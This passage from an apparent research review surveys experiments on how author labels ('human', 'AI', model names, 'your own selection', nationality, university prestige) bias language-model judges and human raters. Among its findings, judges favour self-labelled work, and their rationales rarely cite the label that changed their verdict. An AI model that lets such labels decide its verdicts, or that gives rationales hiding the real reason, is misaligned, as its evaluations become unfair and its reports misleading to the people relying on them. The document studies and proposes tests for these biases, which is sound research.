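Each participant read 12 answers while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers divided the screen into areas and counted the fixations in each, which are the brief pauses when the eye takes in text. People fixated more on the label when it named a human and more on the answer when the label named an AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as people checking answers more closely when the source seems less credible. But the answers contained no planted errors, so the experiment could not show whether people who looked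 longer caught more errors.

For six models with openly available weights, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. When the model produces its next piece of text, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, which is a word or part of a word. They took these weights from the model's last layer at the moment it gave its rating. Since the answer is much longer than the label, they divided the total weight on each by its number of tokens to get a density, and then compared the two:

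$$\text{log ratio} = \log\left(\frac{\text{density on label}}{\text{density on answer}}\right)$$

A positive value means that the average label token got more weight than the average answer token. The value was positive for every model and higher with the human label than with the AI label, which resembles the pattern in people's eye movements.

However, a positive log ratio does not show that the label matters more than the answer, because the measure compares attention per token. Suppose a 10-token label gets a total weight of 0.05 and a 200-token answer gets 0.20. The densities are 0.005 and 0.001, so the log ratio is about 1.6, although the answer gets four times as much attention in total.

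The researchers also measured how uncertain the models were. Before a model outputs a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability $p(y)$ to each possible rating $y$. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

$$E = -\sum_{y=1}^{5} p(y)\log p(y)$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives one rating a 90% probability and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split between two ratings gives 0.69. Entropy was higher when the answer had an AI label, so the models were less certain about the same text. The increase may have little to do with the label's meaning. If a label lowers a rating from a firm 4 to between 3 and 4, the probability spreads over two ratings and entropy rises.

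The placebo label, "[TAG]", helps separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of its presence. Models gave answers with the placebo label ratings closer to those for the human label than to those for the AI label, and the models' entropy was also similar under the human and placebo labels. This suggests that the models mainly marked answers down for the AI label rather than up for the human one. The result need not contradict Marioriyad and colleagues' finding that "unknown" came last, because an answer "generated by an unknown source" sounds suspicious and a meaningless tag does not.

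The placebo also weakens the case that attention explains the ratings, because it often attracted the densest attention of all but did not lower trust as the AI label did. We therefore can't tell from high attention to a label whether the label will raise the rating, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show correlations and do not establish a cause. Attention, entropy and ratings all changed with the label, but any of them could have changed without affecting the others. A stronger test would intervene inside the model, for example by blocking its attention to the label while leaving the label in the prompt. If the difference between ratings disappeared, attention to the label would be part of the cause. Sun and colleagues suggest removing label tokens or moving the label. They also caution against equating a model's attention weights with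 a person's gaze, since these are different processes even though both are called attention and changed in the same direction in this experiment.

### Why fallacy ratings moved so little

Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to labels depends on the task and the model, and that recent models may resist labels because they reason better. The choice of models cannot explain much of the difference in results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated both the comments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment and the health answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but labels had a consistent effect only on ratings of the health answers. In the 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the fallacy experiment, showed a shift of 22 points on stories but only 6 on factual answers.

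The task is a better explanation. A capable judge can tell from the text alone whether an argument commits a fallacy. But whether to trust health advice depends partly on things a reader cannot check in the text, and how well a passage captures a Cockney voice is partly a matter of taste. A source label is more useful for those questions. The lipogram also fits this explanation, because its rule was clear but the models were bad at checking it.

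The format may matter too, because the same label effect could look tiny in a rating experiment and substantial in a choice experiment on the same texts. Sun and colleagues found that a human label raised people's ratings by about 0.13 points, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If people rated two equally good texts independently and chose the one with the higher score, swapping the labels would change the difference between the scores by 0.26 points and move about 12% of choices. This is close to the 13.7 percentage points that Haverals and Martin found in people, although the two tasks differ a lot.

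The disagreement is also partly about statistical significance. For the models that Nahar and colleagues tested, the label had a significant overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly from each other. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for people.

Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the format by having the same models judge the same fallacious comments in both formats, first rating each comment alone and then choosing between two comments on one article. If labels changed the choices but not the ratings, the format would explain most of the disagreement.

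### Labels and the newest models

Most of these judges are from 2025 or earlier, but two experiments from autumn 2026 used current ones. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, which was neutral or suggested a human or AI author, as in "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT".

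He first collected 10,944 scores on four of his own unpublished texts. Compared with the neutral and "Sergey" filenames, AI filenames lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. He then repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models. This time all three judges scored texts with AI filenames 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names.

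The average effect was about a tenth of a point, but effects on particular documents were larger. Sonnet scored an extract from Popov's book 0.23 points higher with an AI filename, and a teaching assignment 0.15 points lower. For the same extract, its highest- and lowest-scoring filenames differed by 0.85 points, which is 44% of the gap between its average scores for the best and worst documents. In the second experiment, less than a fifth of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's scores was consistent across documents, compared with more than 60% for the other two judges.

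In a small exploratory test with one text, the effect of a "Claude" filename on Claude's scores changed when Popov uploaded the file instead of putting its name and text in the prompt. Results from labels typed into prompts may therefore not fully apply to judges that read labeled files.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested how much AI involvement it takes to lower a rating. They used 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that now requires authors to describe their use of AI. They replaced these descriptions with others ranging from no AI use to AI authorship of the whole paper, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers.

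None of the six model reviewers gave significantly different ratings for AI help with writing, code or research than for no AI use. Three gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower ratings on average when told that AI had done everything. Similarly, people reading essays accepted AI more readily as an editor than as an author.

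The statements differed in more than the amount of AI use. All the statements about partial AI use said that the authors take responsibility for the content, but the statement for an AI author did not. The reviewers may have reacted to the lack of a responsible human as well as to AI authorship. Adding a sentence about human responsibility to the AI-author statement would show how much of the drop came from leaving it out.

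### Whether models learned the preference from people

Haverals and Martin propose that models picked up the preference for human authors in training. In ordinary text, mentions of AI writing often come with criticism, so an AI label may make unfavorable words more likely. Preference training could add to this because it rewards models for matching human judgments, which may teach them to defer to people in general. Sun and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that training on human preferences may pass on people's reliance on labels to models.

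The main evidence is that models from many companies lean the same way as people. A bias absorbed from widely shared text would produce this, but so would having learned that a human author is a reasonable sign of quality in some kinds of writing. A judge who is unsure which text is better has a reason to use such a sign. Marioriyad and colleagues' results for other labels are consistent with the second explanation. Judges reacted strongly to labels about education and date, which could plausibly be related to quality, but hardly at all to the author's gender.

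The idea that models simply copied the bias from people also fits the details poorly. Models reacted much more strongly than people overall, and their ratings shifted most on different styles. If they had copied the bias directly from readers, we might expect the Cockney exercise to divide people as sharply as it divided models. Deference learned as a general habit could be stronger than the bias in any one reader, but this explanation is harder to test because it predicts less about which texts will be affected.

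Preference data is also a doubtful source because raters can pass on a reaction to labels only if they see the labels while rating. Arena, for example, hides the models' names until people have voted. A model trained on blind choices might learn that people like certain styles, but it would have no examples of people marking down a text because of its label. Ordinary text is therefore the likelier source of the specific association, though preference training may add a habit of deference.

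The direct test would measure the label effect in one model after it has learned to predict text, again after it has learned to follow instructions, and again after preference training. An effect present at the first stage would suggest that the model learned it from the text it was trained to predict, while one that appeared or grew at the last stage would suggest that preference training contributed. Developers could also train two copies of a model on the same choices, one with labels and one without, and compare how the copies react to labels on new texts.

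### Whether a judge can ignore a label

These experiments mostly varied the labels and kept the instructions fixed, so they do not show whether telling the judge to ignore the label would reduce its effect. Nahar and colleagues did try other instructions, and the scores changed little, but their models had shown little label effect to begin with.

An instruction to disregard the source could also change a judge's rationales without changing its verdicts. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments almost never gave the source as a reason, even when it had changed the verdict, so a judge given this instruction could write exactly the same rationales and still favor the human label. A test would therefore need to swap the labels with and without the instruction and compare how much the verdicts shift in each case.

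Research on other biases may not apply to author labels. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) studies how judges can correct their own biases, but the authority bias it covers comes from fake citations and academic jargon added to wrong answers. A judge can learn to discount those by examining the text, but a false author label doesn't change the answer's text.

Popov suggests removing metadata such as filenames, and averaging scores from several models over several runs. Averaging would reduce effects that vary between judges, but it cannot remove an effect they share. In his second experiment, all three judges scored AI-labeled texts about 0.12 points lower than human-labeled ones, so averaging their scores would leave that gap in place.

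Averaging over labels works better. The judge sees each pair once with the true labels and once with them swapped, so each text gets the benefit of the human label once. In Haverals and Martin's first experiment, the models' rate of choosing GPT-4's text averaged 47.0% across the two label conditions, compared with 49.4% in the blind condition. In the second, the figures were 52.8% and 54.5%. The averages are close to the blind rates, but the method doubles the number of judgments. Labels that can be swapped can usually be deleted, so the method is most useful for auditing a judge that already sees labels. Running a sample of pairs both ways shows how many of the judge's verdicts depend on the labels.

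## How model judges respond to a claimed author's identity

A label can be more specific than "human" or "AI". It can name a particular model, identify the answer as the judge's own, or describe a human author's country, experience or employer. Most of these details change the ratings that model judges give, but whether the ratings rise or fall often depends on which model is judging and what the text is about.

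### Naming a particular model

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no author named, with the true author named, and with two sets of false author names. In one of the false sets, ChatGPT's posts were labeled as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's and Claude's as ChatGPT's. The judges picked the best post for each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

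The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's share of the votes and the name "Gemini" tended to lower it, whoever had written the post. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes without names, 60% with true names and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's name. Gemini also favored Claude's name over its own, giving its own posts 45.3% of its votes without names, 11.3% with true names and 51.4% when they carried Claude's name.

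The paper reports that votes shifted by up to 50 percentage points, although the largest specific shift it describes is Claude's drop of about 42 points. Scores for the three qualities moved by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale, as we would expect if the posts were close in quality.

The sample has only ten titles, so each title accounts for ten points of a judge's vote share. The reported shares are not multiples of ten, so the judges probably voted several times on each title, but repeated votes on the same posts are weak evidence of how the names would affect other posts. The paper reports no significance tests. Its examples also do not fit its conclusion that judges favored posts they believed to be their own. Gemini gave most of its votes to posts with Claude's name, and Claude gave 54% of its votes to its own posts when they carried ChatGPT's name.

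In Popov's experiments with filenames, newer judges showed much smaller effects, and no model's name consistently raised or lowered scores. On his four human-written texts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave scores that were on average 0.28 points higher on a 0–10 scale when the filename credited a rival model than when it was neutral. Gemini 4 Argon's scores were 0.18 points lower, and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores hardly changed. The effect also varied widely between texts. With Claude's name in the filename instead of a rival's, Claude scored the book extract 0.56 points lower and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. A model's reputation can change with each new version, so there is little reason to expect the advantage that "Claude" had in 2025 to last.

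### Telling a judge that an answer is its own

A self-label identifies the model judge as the author of the answer. When the label is a real model name, it combines the effects of the model's reputation and the judge's attitude to its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* separates the two by omitting names and describing items only as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model".

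A judge may give its own essay a high score because it recognizes the style, because the wording is familiar or because the essay is good. The researchers avoided this problem by having the judges score sets of story constraints instead of stories. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each read 200 one-sentence constraints describing events, characters, settings or styles and picked the 20 that would be most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times.

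All the sentences came from the same pool, so their wording could not reveal which model had picked them, but the models' selections still differed in recognizable ways. A simple classifier, which compared each set with the most similar other sets, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have preferred selections like its own even without a label.

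In a blind condition, all ten models rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another) and tellability (whether the constraints give the story a point worth telling). Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

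To find out whether judges gave their own sets more than they deserved, the researchers fitted a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,\text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{set}}$$

The variable "self" is 1 when the judge picked the set and 0 otherwise. The three $u$ terms account for how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's sets usually are and how good this particular set is. After these adjustments, $\beta_S$ is the number of extra points a judge gives a set for being its own.

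With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.18. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that barely distinguished between sets because they gave most of them one of two neighboring scores. When the researchers kept all ten judges but allowed each its own level of self-preference, the average was no longer statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44. Judges varied a lot around that average, so the result is stronger evidence against a strong preference shared by all the judges than against self-preference in any one of them.

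For the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with a set by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each quality. This produced 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored every set with the self-label and again with the "another language model" label, seeing one set at a time. Half the labels were therefore false. The regression for this experiment was

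$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\text{label} + \beta_A\,\text{actual} + \beta_{LA}(\text{label}\times\text{actual}) + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{set}}$$

$\beta_L$ is the label effect, $\beta_A$ is the effect of the actual source, and $\beta_{LA}$ is their interaction. The self-label raised scores by 0.43 points. The other two effects were 0.02 and −0.01, neither statistically significant. Matching the sets for quality is mainly useful for checking the effect of the actual source, which should be near zero if the judge scored both sets alike. The estimate of the label effect is even more reliable because every set appeared with both labels.

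The label affected scores more for dimensionality (0.57 points) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). Scores for dimensionality had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so even the largest effect has a $d$ of roughly 0.36. The table shows how each judge's average score changed from the blind condition.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
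|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

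Every judge scored sets higher with the self-label than with the label "another language model". Six judges raised scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered scores for the rest. For Claude and DeepSeek, only the increase was reliable, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores. Llama lowered its scores under both labels. Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label added 0.15 points and the other label subtracted 0.28, so the penalty for "another language model" accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the labels.

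That penalty may have little to do with the judge's own identity, since most model judges mark text down when a label attributes it to an AI, as "another language model" explicitly does. A third label attributing the constraints to a person would show whether judges favor themselves or mainly mark down other machines. The self-label also came with a statement that the judge had earlier picked these constraints as the most useful, so a high score may reflect consistency with that supposed decision more than favoritism.

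The researchers repeated the labeled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote the proposals to even out their style. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 1–10 scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It made no significant difference to expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12. As a share of the scale, the effect on overall scores was about a third as large as the effect for the story constraints.

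The drop in feasibility scores suggests that judges don't just give higher scores on every criterion to anything labeled as their own. The drop could be a side effect of the higher novelty scores, since a judge that finds an idea more original may expect it to be harder to carry out. The paper does not test this explanation.

### Whether judges prefer their own answers without a label

Most research on self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, has not used labels. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more. This suggested that judges prefer their own work because they recognize it. If so, a self-label could replace recognition by telling the judge that an answer is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias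 in LLM Judges* favors this interpretation of its results, but acknowledges that a label is not the same as recognition.

Another explanation from the same period is that judges give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, and their own text is the most predictable. A judge could then favor its own text without recognizing it. Predictability cannot explain why the score of a set of constraints changed when only the label did, but it could still affect ratings of full texts, where a model's habits of wording are much easier to see.

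Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty. When a model has answered a question wrongly, it often cannot tell which of two answers is right, so it may choose its own wrong answer about half the time even if it doesn't favor its own work.

To test this, they took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and found other models that had also answered them wrongly. The judge compared each wrong answer with the same reference answer, and the researchers calculated the difference:

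$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

Only the excess $\Delta$, which is how much more often a model picks its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, counts as self-preference. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. Its $\Delta$ was therefore 23.3 points, and the other 42 points came from its difficulty with the questions. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B picked its own wrong answers 12.6 points less often than other models'.

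Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also reran the 2024 tests on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 47–50% of the time, but they picked other models' inferior summaries 18–23 points more often, so the first figure alone does not show self-preference. The test is limited because another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior, and because two summaries that both lose to the reference can still differ in quality.

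Larger models tended to show more of the remaining tenth, and Qwen2.5 72B still favored its own wrong answers by 10 to 20 points on tests of math, general knowledge and coding. Asking judges to reason step by step before choosing did not reliably reduce the remainder, and sometimes increased it.

All these judges are now old, but Popov found signs of self-preference in two newer ones. In his second experiment, three models each wrote texts from the same 30 briefs, and models from the same three companies scored them. He used each judge's strictness and the writer's scores from the other judges to estimate what score the judge should give its own company's texts. With neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own company's texts 0.34 points above this estimate and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 above, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 below. Naming the judge's own family in the filename, rather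 than a rival, raised scores by only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

In Popov's experiment, the text mattered more than the label, the reverse of the result with the story constraints. Unlike a list of ready-made sentences, a full text has a style that a judge might recognize or share. A filename is also a weaker cue than a sentence telling the judge that it made the selection. Popov's result does not show that the judges recognized their own work, because a model will probably like text that meets the standards it writes by.

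### Nationality and expected opinions

Labels can also describe a human author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 short statements per topic on 24 sensitive topics, such as lockdowns and media freedom. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

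When no source was given, the four models' agreement with one another's statements averaged more than 90%. All four agreed less when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". The effect was largest for DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

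Naming the author's country reduced some individual ratings to 0%. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal did not match the American system.

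Germani and Spitale suggest that this happens because the models associate people with their government's position and mark down statements that depart from it, not because of hostility to a nationality. The rating would then reflect whether a statement fits its author instead of whether it is right. The results for other topics partly support this. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement rose slightly for statements attributed to a Chinese author (by 1.2 points) and fell slightly for those attributed to an American one (by 1.5 points). On environmental topics, naming a Chinese author made no visible difference.

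The explanation could be tested by attributing statements that follow the Chinese government's position to a person from China. If the explanation is right, agreement should rise, whereas a general bias against Chinese authors would lower it. These results may not apply to judges of answer quality, because the models rated how much they agreed with political claims. The results are most relevant to judges that score political arguments.

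In a test closer to ordinary judging, Popov compared the filenames "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Sergey" on nonpolitical texts. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored them the same, and the other two judges scored "Chen" about 0.05 points lower. Gemini's small average difference combined a 0.24-point gain for "Chen" on the exam answer with a 0.35-point loss on the book extract.

### Why self-labels lowered agreement in one experiment

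Germani and Spitale also found that three of their four models agreed less with statements when told they had written the statements themselves, whether or not this was true. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. These results conflict with those for story constraints, where self-labels raised scores for most judges.

Part of the conflict comes from different comparisons. Germani and Spitale compared self-labeled statements with unlabeled ones, while the 0.43-point effect is the gap between a self-label and another label. Germani and Spitale's three models also agreed less with statements attributed to an unnamed language model or to a person. Almost any source label lowered agreement, so the drop under a self-label may not be specific to self-labels. Agreement with the unlabeled statements was also close to its maximum, which left little room for a label to raise it.

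The subject probably affects ratings too. When DeepSeek was told that it had written one of Grok 2's statements in favor of Taiwan's independence, its agreement fell from 50% to 0%, and it cited the One-China policy. A model trained to be careful about political positions may be stricter with a claim it supposedly made itself, a concern that doesn't arise with a list of story ideas. But being named as the author doesn't always lower a model's agreement on a sensitive subject. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% with statements it supposedly wrote and about 95% with those attributed to the other models.

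A direct comparison would give current judges both kinds of material, each labeled as the judge's own work, labeled as another model's work, and unlabeled. This would show whether the direction of the effect depends on the material, the judges or the choice of baseline.

### Race, gender and disclosed AI help

An author's identity can also change how much a disclosure of AI use affects ratings. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article about health, with a biography and photo of its author. The 18 versions varied the author's race (Asian, Black or White), the author's gender (man, woman or non-binary) and whether a statement said that AI tools had assisted with the article. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B, each rated the same versions a total of 1,260 times.

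People rated the article slightly lower when it disclosed AI help, and this penalty did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender. The models also rated it lower with the disclosure, by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o mini scored Black authors 0.14 points above Asian ones, and Qwen scored women 0.13 points above men. These differences largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI help.

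Cheong and colleagues suggest that training had taught the models to favor groups that have historically faced discrimination, and that this adjustment was easily disrupted by another cue. That is possible, but the effects are tiny, and because they come from a single article, even thousands of ratings can show only how two models react to that article. The biographies also described expertise connected to the author's identity, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities, which could make an author seem better qualified to write about health.

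The lack of an interaction in people's ratings is also uncertain, because only 52.7% of participants correctly recalled the author's race and gender and whether the article disclosed AI help. Many may have missed a cue that the models always had in their input.

### Experts and beginners

Because a program is either correct or not, code can be used to test whether a claim about the author makes a judge more accurate. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages. They added a comment at the top of the code, such as one attributing it to an expert developer or to a beginner, and asked model judges whether the program was correct.

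Comments attributing a program to an expert had small and uneven effects. GPT-4o, for instance, became 4.1 points more likely to accept correct JavaScript programs but no more likely to accept correct Python ones. Comments attributing a program to a beginner had a clearer effect. They made the judges more likely to answer "incorrect" in 95% of the cases tested and changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 points.

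The beginner comment made judges stricter, but not necessarily better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Without the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67.2% of correct JavaScript programs and 27.1% of incorrect ones, a gap of 40.1 points. With the comment, it accepted 48.4% and 17.8%, and the gap shrank to 30.6 points because acceptance fell more for correct programs. On Python, GPT-4o did slightly better with the comment, and its gap rose from 47.8 to 50.6 points.

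Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. The beginner comment changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with about 4 points without this step. This fits the idea that judges use a label more when they have not checked the answer. However, writing test cases also lowered the model's overall accuracy on uncommented programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

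The comment "correct code" affected most judges much more than any comment about the author. It made Llama 3.1 70B 34 points more likely to accept correct Python programs and 25 points more likely to accept incorrect ones. The comment describes the answer rather than its source, but its effect shows that an unsupported statement next to the text being judged may influence a model judge.

### University names and publication records

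Much of the work on status concerns peer reviews written by models. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. They changed only the stated author, who worked at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

Every model favored the highly ranked universities, but usually gave both universities in a comparison the same rating. On papers that the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B rated the higher-ranked university better in 4.3% of comparisons and worse in 1.5%, and the rest were ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite showed the largest difference, with 25.2% better and 7.4% worse.

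The researchers also calculated the expected rating $\sum_r r\,P(r)$ from the model's probability $P(r)$ for each possible rating $r$. By this measure, Ministral favored the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. They conclude that training may hide a preference without removing it.

These percentages count how often one university did better, not by how much. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with 90% probability and a 7 with 10%, for an expected rating of 6.10. If naming a famous university raises the chance of a 7 to 12%, the expected rating becomes 6.12. The paper counts as a win for that university, although its most likely rating is still 6. The preference could therefore be very consistent and still rarely change an outcome.

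When the claimed author was at a highly ranked university, the model QwQ 32B changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances and 3.2% of acceptances to rejections. When the claimed author was at a lower-ranked university, it changed 17.5% of rejections to acceptances and 7.9% of acceptances to rejections. Models also tended to give higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 publications in leading venues than to authors with none.

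Some of these reviewers mentioned the author's affiliation, unlike the judges that almost never mentioned a human or AI label. One wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Another raised a concern about limited resources because the author was at the University of Lagos.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation on the scores models gave to 165 later ICLR papers. Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave average scores of 7.43 with no author named, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an invented, modest-sounding one. Pixtral Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Affiliation also made no significant difference to how many of 145 planted errors the models found.

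The results of *Justice in Judgment* and Alharbi's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If each of Ministral's wins in *Justice in Judgment* was by one point, it favored highly ranked universities by only about 0.03 points on average, and Gemini favored them by about 0.18. Alharbi's models gave prestigious affiliations 0.05 or 0.06 points more than modest ones, which is between those two figures.

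Alharbi's model reviewers were also poorly suited to a test for bias. Without figures or author names, they gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 both to papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 and to papers that humans had scored 6.8. Scores that hardly respond to a paper's quality may not respond much to its author either. The model reviewers found only 12.1% of the planted errors, which left little room for an affiliation to reduce their scrutiny. An instruction to cross-check claims raised that share to 22.2%.

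An affiliation can influence a model's ratings by adding information to the prompt or by calling up what the model already knows. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested these two effects separately. They attached invented CVs, either impressive or unimpressive, to 500 abstracts, and the names of famous researchers to 1,000 others. Four models scored the abstracts on ten criteria, and both kinds of author information distorted the scores. Smaller models were more resistant than larger ones, perhaps because they knew less about the researchers. That explanation fits the famous names better than the invented CVs, which supplied all the relevant information.

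Training may also change how models respond to some kinds of status more than others. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of model reviewers, argues that efforts to align models with human values have not targeted institutional prestige, so nothing offsets the preference for famous universities. This would fit the results of *Justice in Judgment*, where prestigious affiliations brought consistent gains but gender effects varied from model to model. If so, developers could reduce the prestige effect by training against it, but Cheong and colleagues' results suggest that they would need to check whether the correction still works when the label contains other information about the author.

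## What raters still guess when the source is hidden

Raters who aren't told the source can still guess it from the writing. Bullet points may suggest a chatbot, and a personal anecdote may suggest a person. A guess could change a rating in the same way as a label. The rating could also affect the guess, because someone who likes a text may conclude that a person wrote it.

These guesses complicate any comparison with a blind condition. Suppose an answer scores 4.0 when raters believe a person wrote it and 3.7 when they believe an AI did. If a third of the blind raters suspect an AI and the rest assume a person, the blind average is 3.9. The AI label then seems to lower the score by 0.2 and the human label to raise it by 0.1, but that split only reflects how many blind raters suspected an AI. In Festor and colleagues' study of breakup advice, the AI's advice scored almost as high with no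 label as with a human label. We would expect this if a little under a quarter of the unlabeled readers suspected an AI and their suspicion affected scores as much as a label did.

### Believing that a person made one's favorite

*Beauty Is Human* measures how closely liking a work is related to believing that a person made it. It uses data from an online test in late 2024, in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten saw 24 pictures made by people and 26 made by AI. They guessed whether a person or an AI had made each picture and then named their favorite. On average, they guessed correctly for 60.6% of the pictures.

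Of the 11,123 people who took the test, 9,152 named a favorite picture whose source they had also judged, and 76.6% of them thought a person had made it. People who had not chosen those pictures thought so 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone else. It was positive for all 50 pictures and about the same for AI-made favorites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points).

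The gap was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognizing famous paintings does not explain it. Liking a picture did not help people spot human work. AI had made 55.6% of their favorites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures they judged.

Even people who disliked AI art often picked an AI-made picture as their favorite. Among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% did, and 80% of them thought a person had made it. Among those with the most positive opinion, 60% did, and 56% of them thought a person had made it. So a similar share of each group, 37% and 34%, had an AI-made favorite that they thought was human work.

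The raters were readers of one blog, and the organizer made the test harder by removing AI pictures with obvious defects. They named a favorite only after judging every picture, so they may have chosen from those they had already judged human.

To address part of that last problem, the researchers reanalyzed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 participants read ten poems without being told who wrote them. Poets such as Chaucer and Emily Dickinson had written five, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the others. Participants rated each poem on fourteen qualities and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human" for each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale of how good it was. The increase was almost the same for AI poems and human poems.

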